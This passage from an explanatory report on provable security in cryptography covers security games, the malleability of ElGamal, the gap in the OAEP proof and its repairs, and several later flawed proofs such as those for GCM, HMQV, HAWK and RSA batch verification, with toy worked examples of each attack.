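# How cryptography with security proofs was broken: faulty proofs, false assumptions and attacks outside the model

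## What a security proof says and what it assumes

Cryptography is the design and study of methods for keeping information secret and establishing who wrote it, even when others try to read or forge it. In provable security, designers support a scheme with a mathematical argument, called a proof, that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. Many schemes in daily use have such proofs. Attackers have still broken or weakened a good number of them, sometimes even though the mathematics was correct.

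According to Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, cryptographers used to consider a scheme secure until somebody broke it, and the attack could come to light too late. In the 1980s researchers began to define which attacks a scheme had to withstand, state which computational problem they assumed was hard, and then prove that any successful attack would solve that problem.

Most of the schemes in this report encrypt, sign or authenticate messages. Encryption turns a readable message into a ciphertext that only the intended receiver can turn back. In symmetric encryption, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt. For a digital signature, the owner of the two keys signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature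 with the public one. A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job for two parties who share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag for the message, and the receiver uses it to check the tag. Many of these schemes also use a hash function, which compresses data of any length into a short fingerprint. Designers usually want a hash function to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

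### Security as a game

Proving a scheme secure requires a definition of "secure". This definition, called the security model, is a formal statement of what an attacker may do and what counts as a break. An adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme within that model. The model limits the information an adversary receives and the time it may run, but not the method it uses.

Cryptographers usually write the model as a game between the adversary and a challenger, which stands in for the honest users. The basic game for public-key encryption, called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), runs as follows.

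1. The challenger generates a key pair and sends the public key to the adversary.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length and sends them to the challenger.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess as to which message the ciphertext hides.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the distance between its probability of guessing correctly and 1/2 (some authors double this). A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) defines "efficient" and "negligible" using a security parameter, in effect the size of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that parameter. Its advantage is negligible if, as the parameter grows, it eventually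 falls below the inverse of every polynomial.

The game is designed to favor the attacker, who chooses both messages and only has to tell which one was encrypted. The textbook chapter *Public key encryption* gives the simplest example of a natural design that fails, a scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The attacker encrypts the first message with the public key, compares the result with the challenge, and wins every time. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to be randomized.

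An IND-CPA adversary cannot ask for decryptions. Real attackers can sometimes get a receiver to decrypt ciphertexts for them, as Alagic, Barker and colleagues (2025) note in *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms*, guidance for the US standards agency NIST. The stronger game, IND-CCA (indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack), has the same four steps, but the adversary may also send the challenger ciphertexts to decrypt at any point before the final guess. The challenger refuses only the challenge ciphertext, since decrypting it would reveal the answer. Much of the literature calls this game IND-CCA2 and uses IND-CCA1 for a weaker version in which the decryptions stop once the challenge arrives.

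In the game for MACs, the adversary obtains valid tags on as many messages as it likes and wins if it produces a valid tag on a message it never submitted. The standard game for signatures follows the same pattern. A proof that a scheme is secure in one of these games does not show that it is secure in the others, so an encryption scheme can hide messages and still let an attacker alter them.

### ElGamal encryption, proved and broken

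The encryption scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s is a simple example of what a security proof says and what it assumes. The scheme uses a prime p = 2q + 1, where q is also prime, and replaces the result of each multiplication with its remainder after division by p. It also uses a number g whose powers have exactly q different remainders. These q remainders form the group, and every message must be one of them.

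- To make keys, the receiver picks a random x, keeps it secret, and publishes h = gˣ.
- To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a fresh random r and sends the pair (gʳ, hʳ·m).
- To decrypt, the receiver raises the first number to the power x, which gives gʳˣ = hʳ, and divides the second number by the result.

With p = 23 and g = 2, the group has eleven members. If the secret is x = 6, the public key is 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. To send the message 4 with r = 3, the sender computes the first number, 2³ = 8. The mask is 18³, which leaves 13, and 13 × 4 = 52 leaves 6, so the ciphertext is (8, 6). The receiver computes 8⁶, which also leaves 13, and recovers the message 4 as the number that leaves 6 when multiplied by 13.

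Anyone can find the secret 6 here by trying eleven exponents. Real keys use primes of about 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits, which makes the search hopeless. But the security proof needs more than a secret exponent that is hard to find. An eavesdropper sees gˣ in the public key and gʳ in the ciphertext, and the message stays hidden only if the mask gˣʳ still looks random to them. The decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell a triple (gˣ, gʳ, gˣʳ) from a triple (gˣ, gʳ, gᶻ), where z is another random exponent. Cryptographers believe this hardness assumption holds for groups of this kind, but nobody has proved it.

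The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some adversary A wins the IND-CPA game against ElGamal with advantage ε. Kalai (2025, *Lecture 12*) and Shoup both use A to build an algorithm D that attacks DDH. D receives a triple (X, R, T) and must decide whether T is gˣʳ or a random group element. It does so by acting as the challenger in A's IND-CPA game.

1. D sends X to A as the public key.
2. A replies with two messages, m₀ and m₁.
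3. D flips a coin to choose one of them, m_b, and sends A the pair (R, T·m_b).
4. If A guesses the coin correctly, D outputs "genuine". Otherwise D outputs "random".

When T is genuine, A is playing the real security game, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. When T is random, T·m_b is equally likely to be any member of the group whichever message D chose, so A guesses correctly with probability 1/2, even with unlimited computing power. The probability that D outputs "genuine" is therefore exactly ε higher for genuine triples than for random ones. If DDH is true, A's advantage ε must be negligible.

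D is a reduction, an algorithm that would use any successful adversary to solve the supposedly hard problem. It is unusually clean because Shoup proves that the two advantages are exactly equal. Many reductions are far less efficient than the adversary they use, and the factor they lose, called the tightness gap, can be large enough to matter.

Now suppose the attacker can alter the ciphertext as well as read it. Doubling the second number of the ciphertext (8, 6) gives (8, 12). The receiver computes the mask 13 as before, divides 12 by it, and gets 8, which is twice the original message, 4. If that message was a sealed bid, the attacker has doubled it without learning the secret key, the random r or the bid itself.

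The same trick always wins the IND-CCA game. The adversary submits the messages 4 and 3, doubles the second half of the challenge ciphertext, and asks for the result to be decrypted. The rules allow this because the altered ciphertext differs from the challenge. The answer is 8 if the challenge encrypted 4, and 6 if it encrypted 3. Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable, and *On the (in)security of ElGamal in OpenPGP* (De Feo, Poettering and Sorniotti, 2021) treats ElGamal's malleability as common knowledge. The IND-CPA proof is still correct, because it concerns a game in which the adversary cannot have anything decrypted. In 1998 Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical relative of ElGamal with a proof of IND-CCA security from the same DDH assumption. Its decryption procedure first checks that the parts of a ciphertext are consistent with each other, and rejects the ciphertext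 if they are not.

### The parts of a guarantee

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists four components of a security proof: the protocol description, the definitions, the assumptions and the proof itself. It adds the interpretation of the theorem as a fifth stage. A failure in any of the five spoils the guarantee.

A protocol description has to cover every phase, including the choice of parameters and any checks on incoming values. It is inadequate if it relies on a value having the proper form but doesn't require anyone to check, or if it leaves open a choice that affects security. OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted email, did not specify which group ElGamal should use or how to draw the exponents, and De Feo and colleagues found that three software libraries had each made different choices. Some receivers' keys used groups whose size had many small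 factors, and some senders' software saved time by drawing r from a short range. Either practice could be harmless alone, but the combination let an eavesdropper work out much of r one small factor at a time and then search for the rest. De Feo and colleagues recovered a message to one especially weak key in under two and a half hours on a single processor core. Few keys were that weak. Among 2,071 current keys of the suspicious type, the researchers judged that a casual attacker could decrypt messages to at least 15 if the sender used the library behind the popular program GnuPG, and to at least 231 if the sender used Crypto++.

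A security definition specifies the adversary's goal, how it can interact with the users, and its computing power. The definition fails when real attackers can do something it doesn't cover, as with the doubled ciphertext.

A small change of setting can make an assumption false. *Lecture 9* (Katz, Staub and colleagues, 2004) shows this for DDH. The proof above used only half of the nonzero remainders modulo p. Suppose instead that g generates all of them. The even powers of g are then exactly the squares, and a quick calculation recognizes a square. An attacker who sees gˣ and gʳ can therefore tell whether each exponent is even or odd, and so whether gˣʳ is a square. A random gᶻ matches that prediction only half the time, so the attacker can distinguish genuine triples from random ones. ElGamal in this larger group leaks whether the message is a square, although recovering x from gˣ may be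 as hard as ever. ElGamal's original paper used the larger group, and so did OpenPGP's references. A large quantum computer would defeat the Diffie-Hellman schemes now in use, whichever group they use.

A designer can sometimes trade one assumption for another. Kalai describes a version of ElGamal that hashes the mask. Its proof only needs to assume that gˣʳ is hard to compute, a weaker assumption than DDH. But the proof also treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary public function with perfectly random outputs, though no real hash function is one.

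A security proof can have a gap in its argument, and then, as Koblitz and Menezes put it, the assurance "completely disappears". A correct proof can still be of little use if its tightness gap leaves no meaningful guarantee at practical key sizes, or if the reduction relies on an algorithm that exists mathematically but that nobody knows how to write down.

People misinterpret a theorem when they think it guarantees more than it does. A buyer who reads "provably secure" on a product may not know that the proof covered only eavesdroppers, or that it used an idealized hash function.

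A security proof usually does not cover the implementation. It deals with a mathematical object, which somebody has to turn into a program that runs on a device. Alagic and colleagues treat theoretical, implementation and deployment security as separate conditions, each essential. They warn that a theoretically secure scheme is likely to be insecure in practice if its programmers take no precautions against side channels, such as the time a computation takes, which can leak information from a running device. Testing catches some errors but can miss those that appear only on rare inputs, because a validation laboratory compares the program's output with the correct answer on a small number of inputs, often random ones.

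The other is randomness. The definitions let the algorithms draw uniformly random numbers whenever they need them, but a real computer needs a source for those numbers, and the source can be faulty. Suppose a faulty generator in ElGamal produces r = 3 a second time, and the sender encrypts the message 9. The ciphertext is (8, 2), and the repeated 8 shows that r was reused. An attacker who knows that the earlier message was 4 divides the 6 in the earlier ciphertext by 4 to get the mask 13, then divides the new 2 by 13 to get 9. This attack works even if DDH is true and the proof is correct.

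### What a correct proof rules out

When the parts hold, the result is strong. The argument for ElGamal does not depend on how A works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Anyone with an efficient way to win the IND-CPA game would also have an efficient way to refute DDH. Cryptanalysts can therefore concentrate on DDH, a short mathematical problem whose hardness many other schemes also assume, instead of starting again with every new design.

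People who test a system can also use the theorem to decide where to spend their time. Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can focus on the assumptions and on other types of attack. They also cite a remark by Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, that attackers can read the theorem too and will put their effort elsewhere.

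## The gap in the OAEP proof and its repair

Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP) prepares a message for encryption with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway's *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994) presented it with security proofs, and cryptographers came to believe that those proofs covered chosen-ciphertext attack (the IND-CCA game). Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) showed that a step was missing and that no argument of the usual kind could supply it. By then OAEP was part of the industry standard for RSA encryption.

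### How OAEP works

An RSA public key consists of a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. The function f(w), defined as the remainder when wᵉ is divided by N, is a trapdoor permutation. It is one-to-one and anyone can compute it, but nobody knows an efficient way to invert it without the primes. Cryptographers assume that f is one-way, meaning that no efficient algorithm can recover a random w from f(w).

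Applying f directly to a message is insecure. As Pointcheval (2002) points out in *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA*, the encryption is not randomized, and an attacker can double the hidden message by multiplying the ciphertext by 2ᵉ. One-wayness is also a weak property, because it only prevents an attacker from recovering all of w, and a one-way function can still reveal half of its input.

Programmers in the early 1990s therefore mixed the message with random bits before applying f, using recipes that had no proof. Bellare and Rogaway expected them to keep those recipes unless a proven scheme was just as convenient. Such a scheme would have to apply f only once, produce a ciphertext no longer than the output of f, and leave room for a message nearly that long. Their proven scheme of 1993 failed the second requirement because its ciphertext was longer than the output of f by the length of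 the message.

OAEP meets all these conditions. It uses two public hash functions, G and H, and the XOR operation, written ⊕. XOR compares two strings of bits and puts a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same string restores the original. To encrypt a message m, the sender does the following.

1. Add k₁ zeros to the end of m, and pick a random string r of k₀ bits.
2. Compute s = G(r) ⊕ (m followed by the zeros).
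3. Compute t = H(s) ⊕ r.
4. Send f(s‖t), where s‖t is s with t written after it.

The receiver inverts f to get s and t, then computes r = H(s) ⊕ t and G(r) ⊕ s. If the last result ends in k₁ zeros, the rest of it is the message. Otherwise the receiver rejects the ciphertext. *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (Boldyreva, 2009) gives 128 as the typical value of both k₀ and k₁, which leaves 768 bits for the message if N is 1,024 bits long.

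For a toy example, take a two-bit message m, padded with two zeros, and a three-bit r. Let m = 10 and r = 011, and suppose G(011) = 0110 and H(1110) = 101. Then s = 0110 ⊕ 1000 = 1110 and t = 101 ⊕ 011 = 110, so the sender transmits f(1110110).

### The argument that decryptions are no help

Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP is IND-CPA secure if f is one-way and G and H are random oracles. This proof is correct, and it works even without the zeros. The zeros are meant to protect against attackers who can have ciphertexts decrypted.

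The reduction must answer such attackers' decryption requests just as the real receiver would, but it has no secret key, because its task is to invert f. Bellare and Rogaway's solution depends on the random oracles. The adversary can learn a value of G or H only by querying the oracle, and the reduction answers these queries, so it can keep a list of them. Suppose the adversary submits a ciphertext, and call the values inside it s, t and r.

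- If the adversary never asked for H(s), then r = H(s) ⊕ t is random from its point of view, and it is very unlikely to have asked for G(r).
- If it never asked for G(r), then G(r) ⊕ s is random too, and ends in k₁ zeros with a probability of only 1 in 2 to the power k₁. The receiver would almost certainly reject the ciphertext.
- If it asked for both, both questions are on the list. The reduction tries every pair of listed questions until one pair reproduces the ciphertext, and reads off the message.

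So the reduction can decrypt any ciphertext it can match by searching the list and reject all others. For an adversary that makes 2⁶⁰ queries to G, with k₀ and k₁ at 128 bits, Bellare and Rogaway's bound on the chance of a wrong answer is about 2⁻⁶⁸. They called this property plaintext awareness, since nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing its message. An attacker who already knows the message gains nothing from having the ciphertext decrypted, so they concluded that OAEP was secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. About this last step they wrote, "We omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear."

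### The missing case

Bellare and Rogaway's definition of plaintext awareness considered an attacker who has never seen anyone else's ciphertext. In the IND-CCA game, the adversary holds the challenge ciphertext, which the challenger made by computing G(r) and H(s). Those two queries are not on the list of the adversary's queries, although the ciphertexts it later submits can depend on the answers. The reduction cannot add them to the list because it does not know r and s. If it did, it could compute t and would already have s‖t, the value it is trying to extract from the adversary.

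Let r, s and t now be the values inside the challenge, and r′, s′ and t′ those inside a different ciphertext that the adversary submits. If s′ = s, then t′ must differ from t, so r′ differs from r. G(r′) is then unrelated to the challenge, the zeros will almost never appear, and the reduction can safely reject. But if r′ = r and s′ differs from s, the receiver unmasks s′ with G(r), which the adversary never asked for, and the result ends in zeros whenever s′ and s have the same last k₁ bits. The real receiver then decrypts the ciphertext, while the reduction finds nothing on its list and rejects it. The adversary is no longer playing the real game, so the proof fails.

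The 1994 argument does establish the weaker IND-CCA1 security, which Shoup calls much less useful. IND-CCA1 does not cover an attacker who intercepts a ciphertext and then tricks the receiver into decrypting related ones.

In 1998, Bellare, Rogaway, Pointcheval and another colleague strengthened the definition of plaintext awareness by letting the attacker also obtain ciphertexts made by others. They proved that this stronger property, together with IND-CPA security, gives IND-CCA security. According to Pointcheval, everybody believed in OAEP's security, but nobody then showed that it had the stronger property. The 1998 proof and the earlier one for OAEP were both valid, but together they did not establish that OAEP was IND-CCA secure.

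### Shoup's counterexample

Shoup also described a trapdoor permutation that would make OAEP insecure. He started from a hypothetical one-way trapdoor permutation f₀ that is "XOR-malleable", meaning that anyone given f₀(t) and any string δ can compute f₀(t ⊕ δ) without learning t. He then used f₀ to build a larger permutation, f(s‖t) = s‖f₀(t), which reveals s but is still one-way because recovering the whole input requires inverting f₀.

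With this f, the OAEP ciphertext of m is s‖f₀(t). The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Choose any nonzero string d as long as the message, and compute s′ = s ⊕ (d followed by k₁ zeros).
2. Compute δ = H(s) ⊕ H(s′), which is possible because s is visible.
3. Use the malleability of f₀ to turn f₀(t) into f₀(t′), where t′ = t ⊕ δ.
4. Ask for the decryption of s′‖f₀(t′).

The receiver inverts f₀ and computes H(s′) ⊕ t′ = H(s′) ⊕ t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′). The two copies of H(s′) cancel, leaving H(s) ⊕ t, which is the original r. Next the receiver computes G(r) ⊕ s′ = G(r) ⊕ s ⊕ (d followed by zeros), which is (m ⊕ d) followed by zeros. The zeros are intact, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns m ⊕ d. XORing this with d gives m.

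In the toy example the attacker sees 1110 and f₀(110). With d = 01, s′ is 1110 ⊕ 0100 = 1010. If H(1010) = 001, then δ = 101 ⊕ 001 = 100, and the attacker turns f₀(110) into f₀(010). The receiver gets r = 001 ⊕ 010 = 011, as before, and then computes 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. The last two bits are zeros, so the attacker has made a valid encryption of 11, which is 10 ⊕ 01, without asking for G(011).

Nobody knows whether a function like f₀ exists. Shoup therefore proved a result about a hypothetical setting in which every algorithm can query an oracle. The oracle computes a random permutation f₀, inverts it for anyone who holds the secret key, and changes f₀(t) into f₀(t ⊕ δ) on request. An attacker without the key still has only a negligible chance of inverting f₀. In this setting, f is one-way but OAEP built on it is insecure.

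Reductions are usually black-box, meaning that they feed inputs to the adversary and the permutation and use only the outputs. Such a reduction has to work for every adversary and every permutation, including hypothetical ones. A black-box reduction from inverting f to breaking OAEP would therefore also work in Shoup's setting, where OAEP is broken and nobody can invert f, so no such reduction exists. All the arguments published in 1994 and 1998 were black-box, so none of them could have been completed.

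The result is not an attack on RSA-OAEP, the version that people use. That version could still have a proof that exploits some special feature of RSA or assumes more about f than one-wayness. Shoup gave a reason to take the imaginary f₀ seriously, which is that RSA is malleable in a similar way, with multiplication in place of XOR. Anyone can turn tᵉ into (tb)ᵉ by multiplying it by bᵉ. If the designers had combined H(s) and r by multiplication modulo N, the scheme would fall to the same attack when used with a permutation that left s visible and applied RSA to t. One would expect a sound general proof of OAEP to carry over to that variant.

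### Three repairs

The attacker in the counterexample has to query H(s), which it can do only because f reveals s. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues turned this observation into a proof in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2004). Until the adversary queries H(s), the challenge's r is random from its point of view, and a ciphertext it submits has only a very small chance of containing the same r. The reduction can therefore correctly reject any ciphertext it cannot find on its list. If the adversary does query H(s), the reduction finds s among the queries and so recovers part of the input to f.

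OAEP is therefore IND-CCA secure, with G and H as random oracles, if f is partial-domain one-way, meaning that no efficient algorithm can recover s from f(s‖t). This is a stronger assumption than one-wayness, because finding part of an input may be easier than finding all of it, as with Shoup's f, which reveals all of s.

For RSA the two assumptions turn out to be equivalent. Suppose an algorithm can find s, the upper part of the number w = s‖t, from wᵉ. To find all of w, run the algorithm on wᵉ, then multiply wᵉ by αᵉ for a random α and run it again. The second input is the encryption of αw, so the second run gives the upper part of αw modulo N. Call the two upper parts u and v, and the two unknown lower parts a and b. Multiplying the first number by α gives the second, so

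αa − b = (v − αu) · 2^k₀ modulo N.

Both unknowns have only k₀ bits. When k₀ is 128 and N has 1,024 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs and far more possible remainders modulo N, so the equation nearly always has a single solution. Lattice reduction, a standard technique, finds it quickly. It can fail for some values of α, but at these sizes they are fewer than one in 2⁷⁶⁰. The solution gives a, the lower part of w, which completes w.

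Shoup had already found a separate proof for RSA with exponent 3. When the reduction has s′ from the list of questions to H, the only unknown left in the submitted ciphertext is t′. An algorithm by Don Coppersmith can solve for t′ as long as it is smaller than the e-th root of N. With e = 3 and a 1,024-bit N, the limit is about 341 bits and t′ has only 128, so the reduction can recover t′ and decrypt without relying on a question to G. With the popular exponent 65,537, the limit is less than one bit, so the method is useless. Shoup noted the irony that Coppersmith had regarded the algorithm as a reason to avoid exponent 3.

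The other option was to change the scheme, as Shoup did with OAEP+. It replaces the fixed zeros with a check value H′(r‖m), where H′ is a third hash function, so s becomes G(r) ⊕ m followed by H′(r‖m). An attacker who alters the message but keeps r would need the check value for the new message, and can't compute it without knowing r. Shoup proved in the random oracle model that OAEP+ is IND-CCA secure for any one-way trapdoor permutation. OAEP+ requires almost no more computation than OAEP.

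The check value must include r. If it were a hash of m alone, an attacker who guessed m could compute how the hash would change and alter s to match. An earlier draft of Shoup's paper claimed that this simpler variant was also provably secure, but Jean-Sébastien Coron pointed out the mistake.

### What the repaired bound guarantees

The theorem of Fujisaki and colleagues comes with an explicit bound. Suppose an adversary runs for time T and breaks RSA-OAEP with advantage ε, here on the doubled scale where 1 means always guessing correctly. It makes g queries to G, h queries to H and c decryption requests, and N has k bits. With k₀ and k₁ both at 128, there is an algorithm that inverts RSA with

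- probability at least ε²/4 − ε·[(cg + 2c + g)/2¹²⁸ + 32/2ᵏ⁻²⁵⁶], and
- running time at most 2T + h(h + 2g)·k³, up to a constant factor in the second term.

With 2⁶⁰ queries to each hash function and 2³⁰ decryptions, the bracket is about 2⁻³⁸, which is too small to matter in practice. The square in the first term weakens the bound more. It appears because the algorithm has to succeed twice, on wᵉ and on its multiple. An adversary with an advantage of 1 in 1,000 yields an algorithm that inverts RSA about once in 4 million attempts.

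The worst problem is the reduction's running time. With the same 2⁶⁰ queries to each hash function, h(h + 2g) is about 3 × 2¹²⁰, and for a 1,024-bit N the factor k³ multiplies this by 2³⁰, giving more than 2¹⁵⁰ steps. Cryptographers at the time estimated that factoring such an N, which breaks RSA outright, takes between 2⁷⁰ and 2⁸⁰ steps. Because the reduction is so much slower than factoring, it doesn't contradict the assumption that RSA is secure, and the theorem therefore doesn't rule out the adversary assumed at the start.

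Pointcheval, who co-authored the repair, calculated that the modulus must have more than 4,096 bits for the reduction to give a meaningful guarantee. For a 1,024-bit modulus, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which computers could already perform easily in 2002. He added that the proof fails to rule out such an attack, but that this does not mean one exists. Keys of 2,048 bits are also well below his threshold. Boldyreva estimated that keys four times as long as the then standard 1,024 bits would make decryption 64 times slower, and considered that impractical.

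Boldyreva also pointed out that the theorem concerns an adversary with a single challenge ciphertext. Real attackers can collect many, and the general result for that case allows their advantage to grow in proportion to the number of ciphertexts. A million ciphertexts could therefore weaken the guarantee by a factor of a million.

OAEP+ avoids the squared probability, but its general reduction still takes time proportional to g times h, and Shoup conceded that it too gives no useful guarantee for 1,024-bit keys. He obtained an essentially tight reduction for OAEP+ when the RSA exponent is 3. Boldyreva favored a smaller change, which Kazukuni Kobara and Hideki Imai had proposed in 2002. The sender applies RSA only to s, or to part of it, and transmits t in the clear. The reduction can then use t to check which of the attacker's queries to H contains the right s, so it no longer has to try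 every pair. She proved that this version stays nearly as secure as RSA however many ciphertexts the attacker sees.

### Six years in use

Fujisaki and colleagues first posted their repair in November 2000, soon after Shoup circulated his paper. By then the gap had existed for six years, and OAEP had gone from a conference paper to a standard. A practical attack in 1998 on the older, unproven RSA padding helped its adoption. The company RSA included OAEP in version 2.0 of its PKCS #1 standard, largely because it was the only efficient RSA scheme thought to have a proof. IEEE also included it in its P1363 standard.

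Nobody had to withdraw RSA-OAEP, but Shoup wrote that it is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The designers had meant OAEP to work with any trapdoor permutation, and the standards happened to use RSA, for which recovering part of the input is as hard as recovering all of it. This follows from the same multiplicative property that lets an attacker double a message under plain RSA. Fujisaki and colleagues concluded that people could still trust RSA-OAEP, but warned that anyone using OAEP with another permutation would need to take more care.

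*Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP* presents a computer-verified proof and corrects small errors that had remained in the published proofs. In *New Proof for Plain OAEP*, Liao, Ge and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to attackers with quantum computers, since a variant of NTRU, a candidate for replacing RSA, also used OAEP. A sound proof did not protect every implementation. In 2001, after the repair, James Manger published a practical attack on RSA-OAEP. It worked because the conditions of the proof did not hold, as Bhargavan, Hellekalek and colleagues said in a panel discussion in *Provable Security*.

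## Errors found later in other published proofs

Researchers were able to repair the OAEP proof, at least for RSA, but other errors have done more damage. Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes when somebody finds a mistake in a security proof. Researchers may patch the proof or find another one for the same result, perhaps after a small change to the scheme. They may have to accept a weaker theorem, with stronger assumptions or a larger tightness gap. They may find no satisfactory proof but still have a convincing informal argument that the attacks fail. Finally, a realistic attack may show that the theorem was false. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming that an attack exists until somebody shows otherwise.

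They list ten major flawed proofs, all for subjects of practical importance.

| Subject | Proof published | Error published |
|---|---|---|
| Padding for RSA encryption (OAEP) | 1994 | 2001 |
| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 |
| Encryption to an identity, such as an email address | 2003 | 2005 |
| Authenticated encryption (GCM) | 2004 | 2012 |
| Key agreement (HMQV) | 2005 | 2007 |
| Message authentication codes (CBC-MAC and EMAC) | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 |
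| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| Encryption of messages of awkward length (XLS) | 2007 | 2014 |
| Tweakable encryption, which takes an extra public input | 2007 | 2015 |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 |

Seven of the ten proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. Six of the errors went undiscovered for seven years or more. Many of the proofs relied on a condition that the scheme did not guarantee, such as all messages being different or a key being well formed.

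### Proofs that survived in some form

The error in EMAC's security proof had the mildest outcome, because researchers found a correct proof of the same claim. EMAC is a message authentication code that chains a block cipher along the message and then encrypts the result with a second key. For CBC-MAC, which omits the second encryption, the repaired proof has a looser bound.

GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, also remained provably secure, but with a looser bound. It encrypts a series of counter values and XORs the results with the message. If the counters for two messages overlap, parts of both messages are masked with the same values, and an eavesdropper learns how those parts differ. The designers' proof needed a limit on the probability of an overlap. The starting counter depends on the nonce, a value the sender uses only once, which is usually 96 bits long. In 2012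 Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that the limit was wrong for nonces of other lengths. GCM hashes these to get the starting counter, and some pairs of them are more likely to produce overlapping counters than the designers had calculated. The term for overlaps in the new bound had a constant of 2²², about four million, which a later analysis cut to 32.

A 2008 paper claimed to prove that six rounds of a standard construction turn a random oracle into an equivalent of an ideal cipher, an imaginary block cipher that behaves like an independent random permutation for every key. In 2011 other researchers showed that the proof was incorrect and proved the result for 14 rounds instead, with a large tightness gap.

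Koblitz and Menezes give no example of a scheme left with only an informal argument, but the encryption scheme POEx comes close. Its designers repaired their proof by defining a new, stronger property for hash functions, but did not name a practical hash function that has it. Anyone who uses POEx with a real hash function needs other reasons to believe it is secure.

### Keys that nobody checked

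In a key agreement protocol, two parties exchange public values and derive a shared secret key from them. In 2005, Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a variant of the older MQV protocol, with a proof that HMQV was secure. MQV required each party to check the other's public key. Krawczyk's proof did not seem to need this check, so he dropped it to save time.

The check was meant to stop a known attack. For example, the small group used earlier to illustrate ElGamal has eleven members modulo 23, and 22 is not one of them. If Bob sends Alice 22, she raises it to her secret power x. Since 22² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, she gets 1 if x is even and 22 if x is odd. If Bob can tell which result she got, he learns one bit of her secret. In a group with more small factors, he can send other such values and learn more. Alice can protect herself by raising the incoming value to the power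 11 and rejecting it unless the result is 1.

In 2007, Menezes, who had helped to design MQV, reported flaws in the HMQV proof. Some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to the attack that the omitted check had prevented.

A similar omission affected HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature schemes that resist quantum computers. Its specification claimed several properties besides resistance to forgery, including that a signature fits only one message even if the signer chose the public key dishonestly. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this claim and two related ones. HAWK's reference verifier does almost nothing to check a public key beyond decoding it, so Dao could construct degenerate keys for which an all-zero signature is valid for practically any message.

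Dao traced the error to an analysis published in 2024, which missed one case and assumed in three other steps that the adversary's keys had the properties of honest ones. HAWK's key generator already rejects keys like Dao's. If the verifier made the same check, one of the three security properties would provably hold for a limited class of keys, but Dao does not claim that the check would fully restore the other two. These attacks do not let anyone forge a signature under an honest key. A separate attack recovers secret keys and concerns HAWK's hardness assumption.

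### Three copies of an unsigned message

Checking many RSA signatures one at a time can be slow. *Fast Batch Verification for Modular Exponentiation and Digital Signatures*, by Bellare, Garay and Rabin, proposed a faster test called screening in 1998. The signature on a message M is the number s for which sᵉ equals the hash H(M) modulo N. Screening multiplies all the signatures in a batch together, raises the product to the power e, and compares the result with the product of all the hashes.

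The test only has to show that the signer signed every message at some point, not that every signature is correct. This may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether a set of electronic coins is genuine. Under the security definition, an adversary wins if it produces a batch that passes the test but contains a message the signer never signed. Bellare and colleagues stated a theorem that ruled out such an attack unless RSA is easy to invert.

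A simple attack works when e = 3. The attacker takes a message M with a genuine signature s, and a message M′ that nobody has signed. They replace s with H(M′)·s and add three copies of M′, each with 1 as its signature. The product of the signatures is H(M′)·s, whose cube is H(M′)³·H(M). The product of the hashes is also H(M′)³·H(M), so the batch passes.

As a toy example, let N = 33, s = 2, H(M) = 8 and H(M′) = 5. The altered signature is 10 and the other three are 1, so the cube of their product is 1,000. The product of the hashes, 8 × 5 × 5 × 5, is also 1,000, so the bank accepts an unsigned coin. A separate check of that coin's signature would fail, because 1³ is not 5.

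The proof assumed that all the messages in a batch are different, but the definition did not require it. The assumption matters in a standard type of reduction, which tries to find the cube root of a number y and answers the adversary's hash queries itself. It makes y the hash of one message and gives all the others hashes whose cube roots it knows. If the adversary's batch contains the chosen message once, the reduction divides the product of the signatures by the known roots and is left with the cube root of y. If the batch contains that message three times, the division leaves the cube root of y³, so the reduction gets back y instead of its cube root.

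Bellare and colleagues had described a batch that passes the test even though it contains one message twice, with two wrong signatures. They correctly considered this harmless because the signer had signed that message. To pass off an unsigned message, the attack needs as many copies of it as the exponent e. Three copies are enough here because e is 3, but the popular exponent 65,537 would require 65,537 copies, which would be conspicuous.

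The theorem holds if the test rejects repeated messages, but the user must then enforce this condition. In *Unrestricted Aggregate Signatures*, Bellare, Namprempre and Neven (2006) argued that such restrictions invite mistakes and rule out interesting applications. They were discussing a related type of scheme, which combines many signatures into one, and their new proofs made the restriction unnecessary for that type.

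### OCB2 and the mask used in two ways

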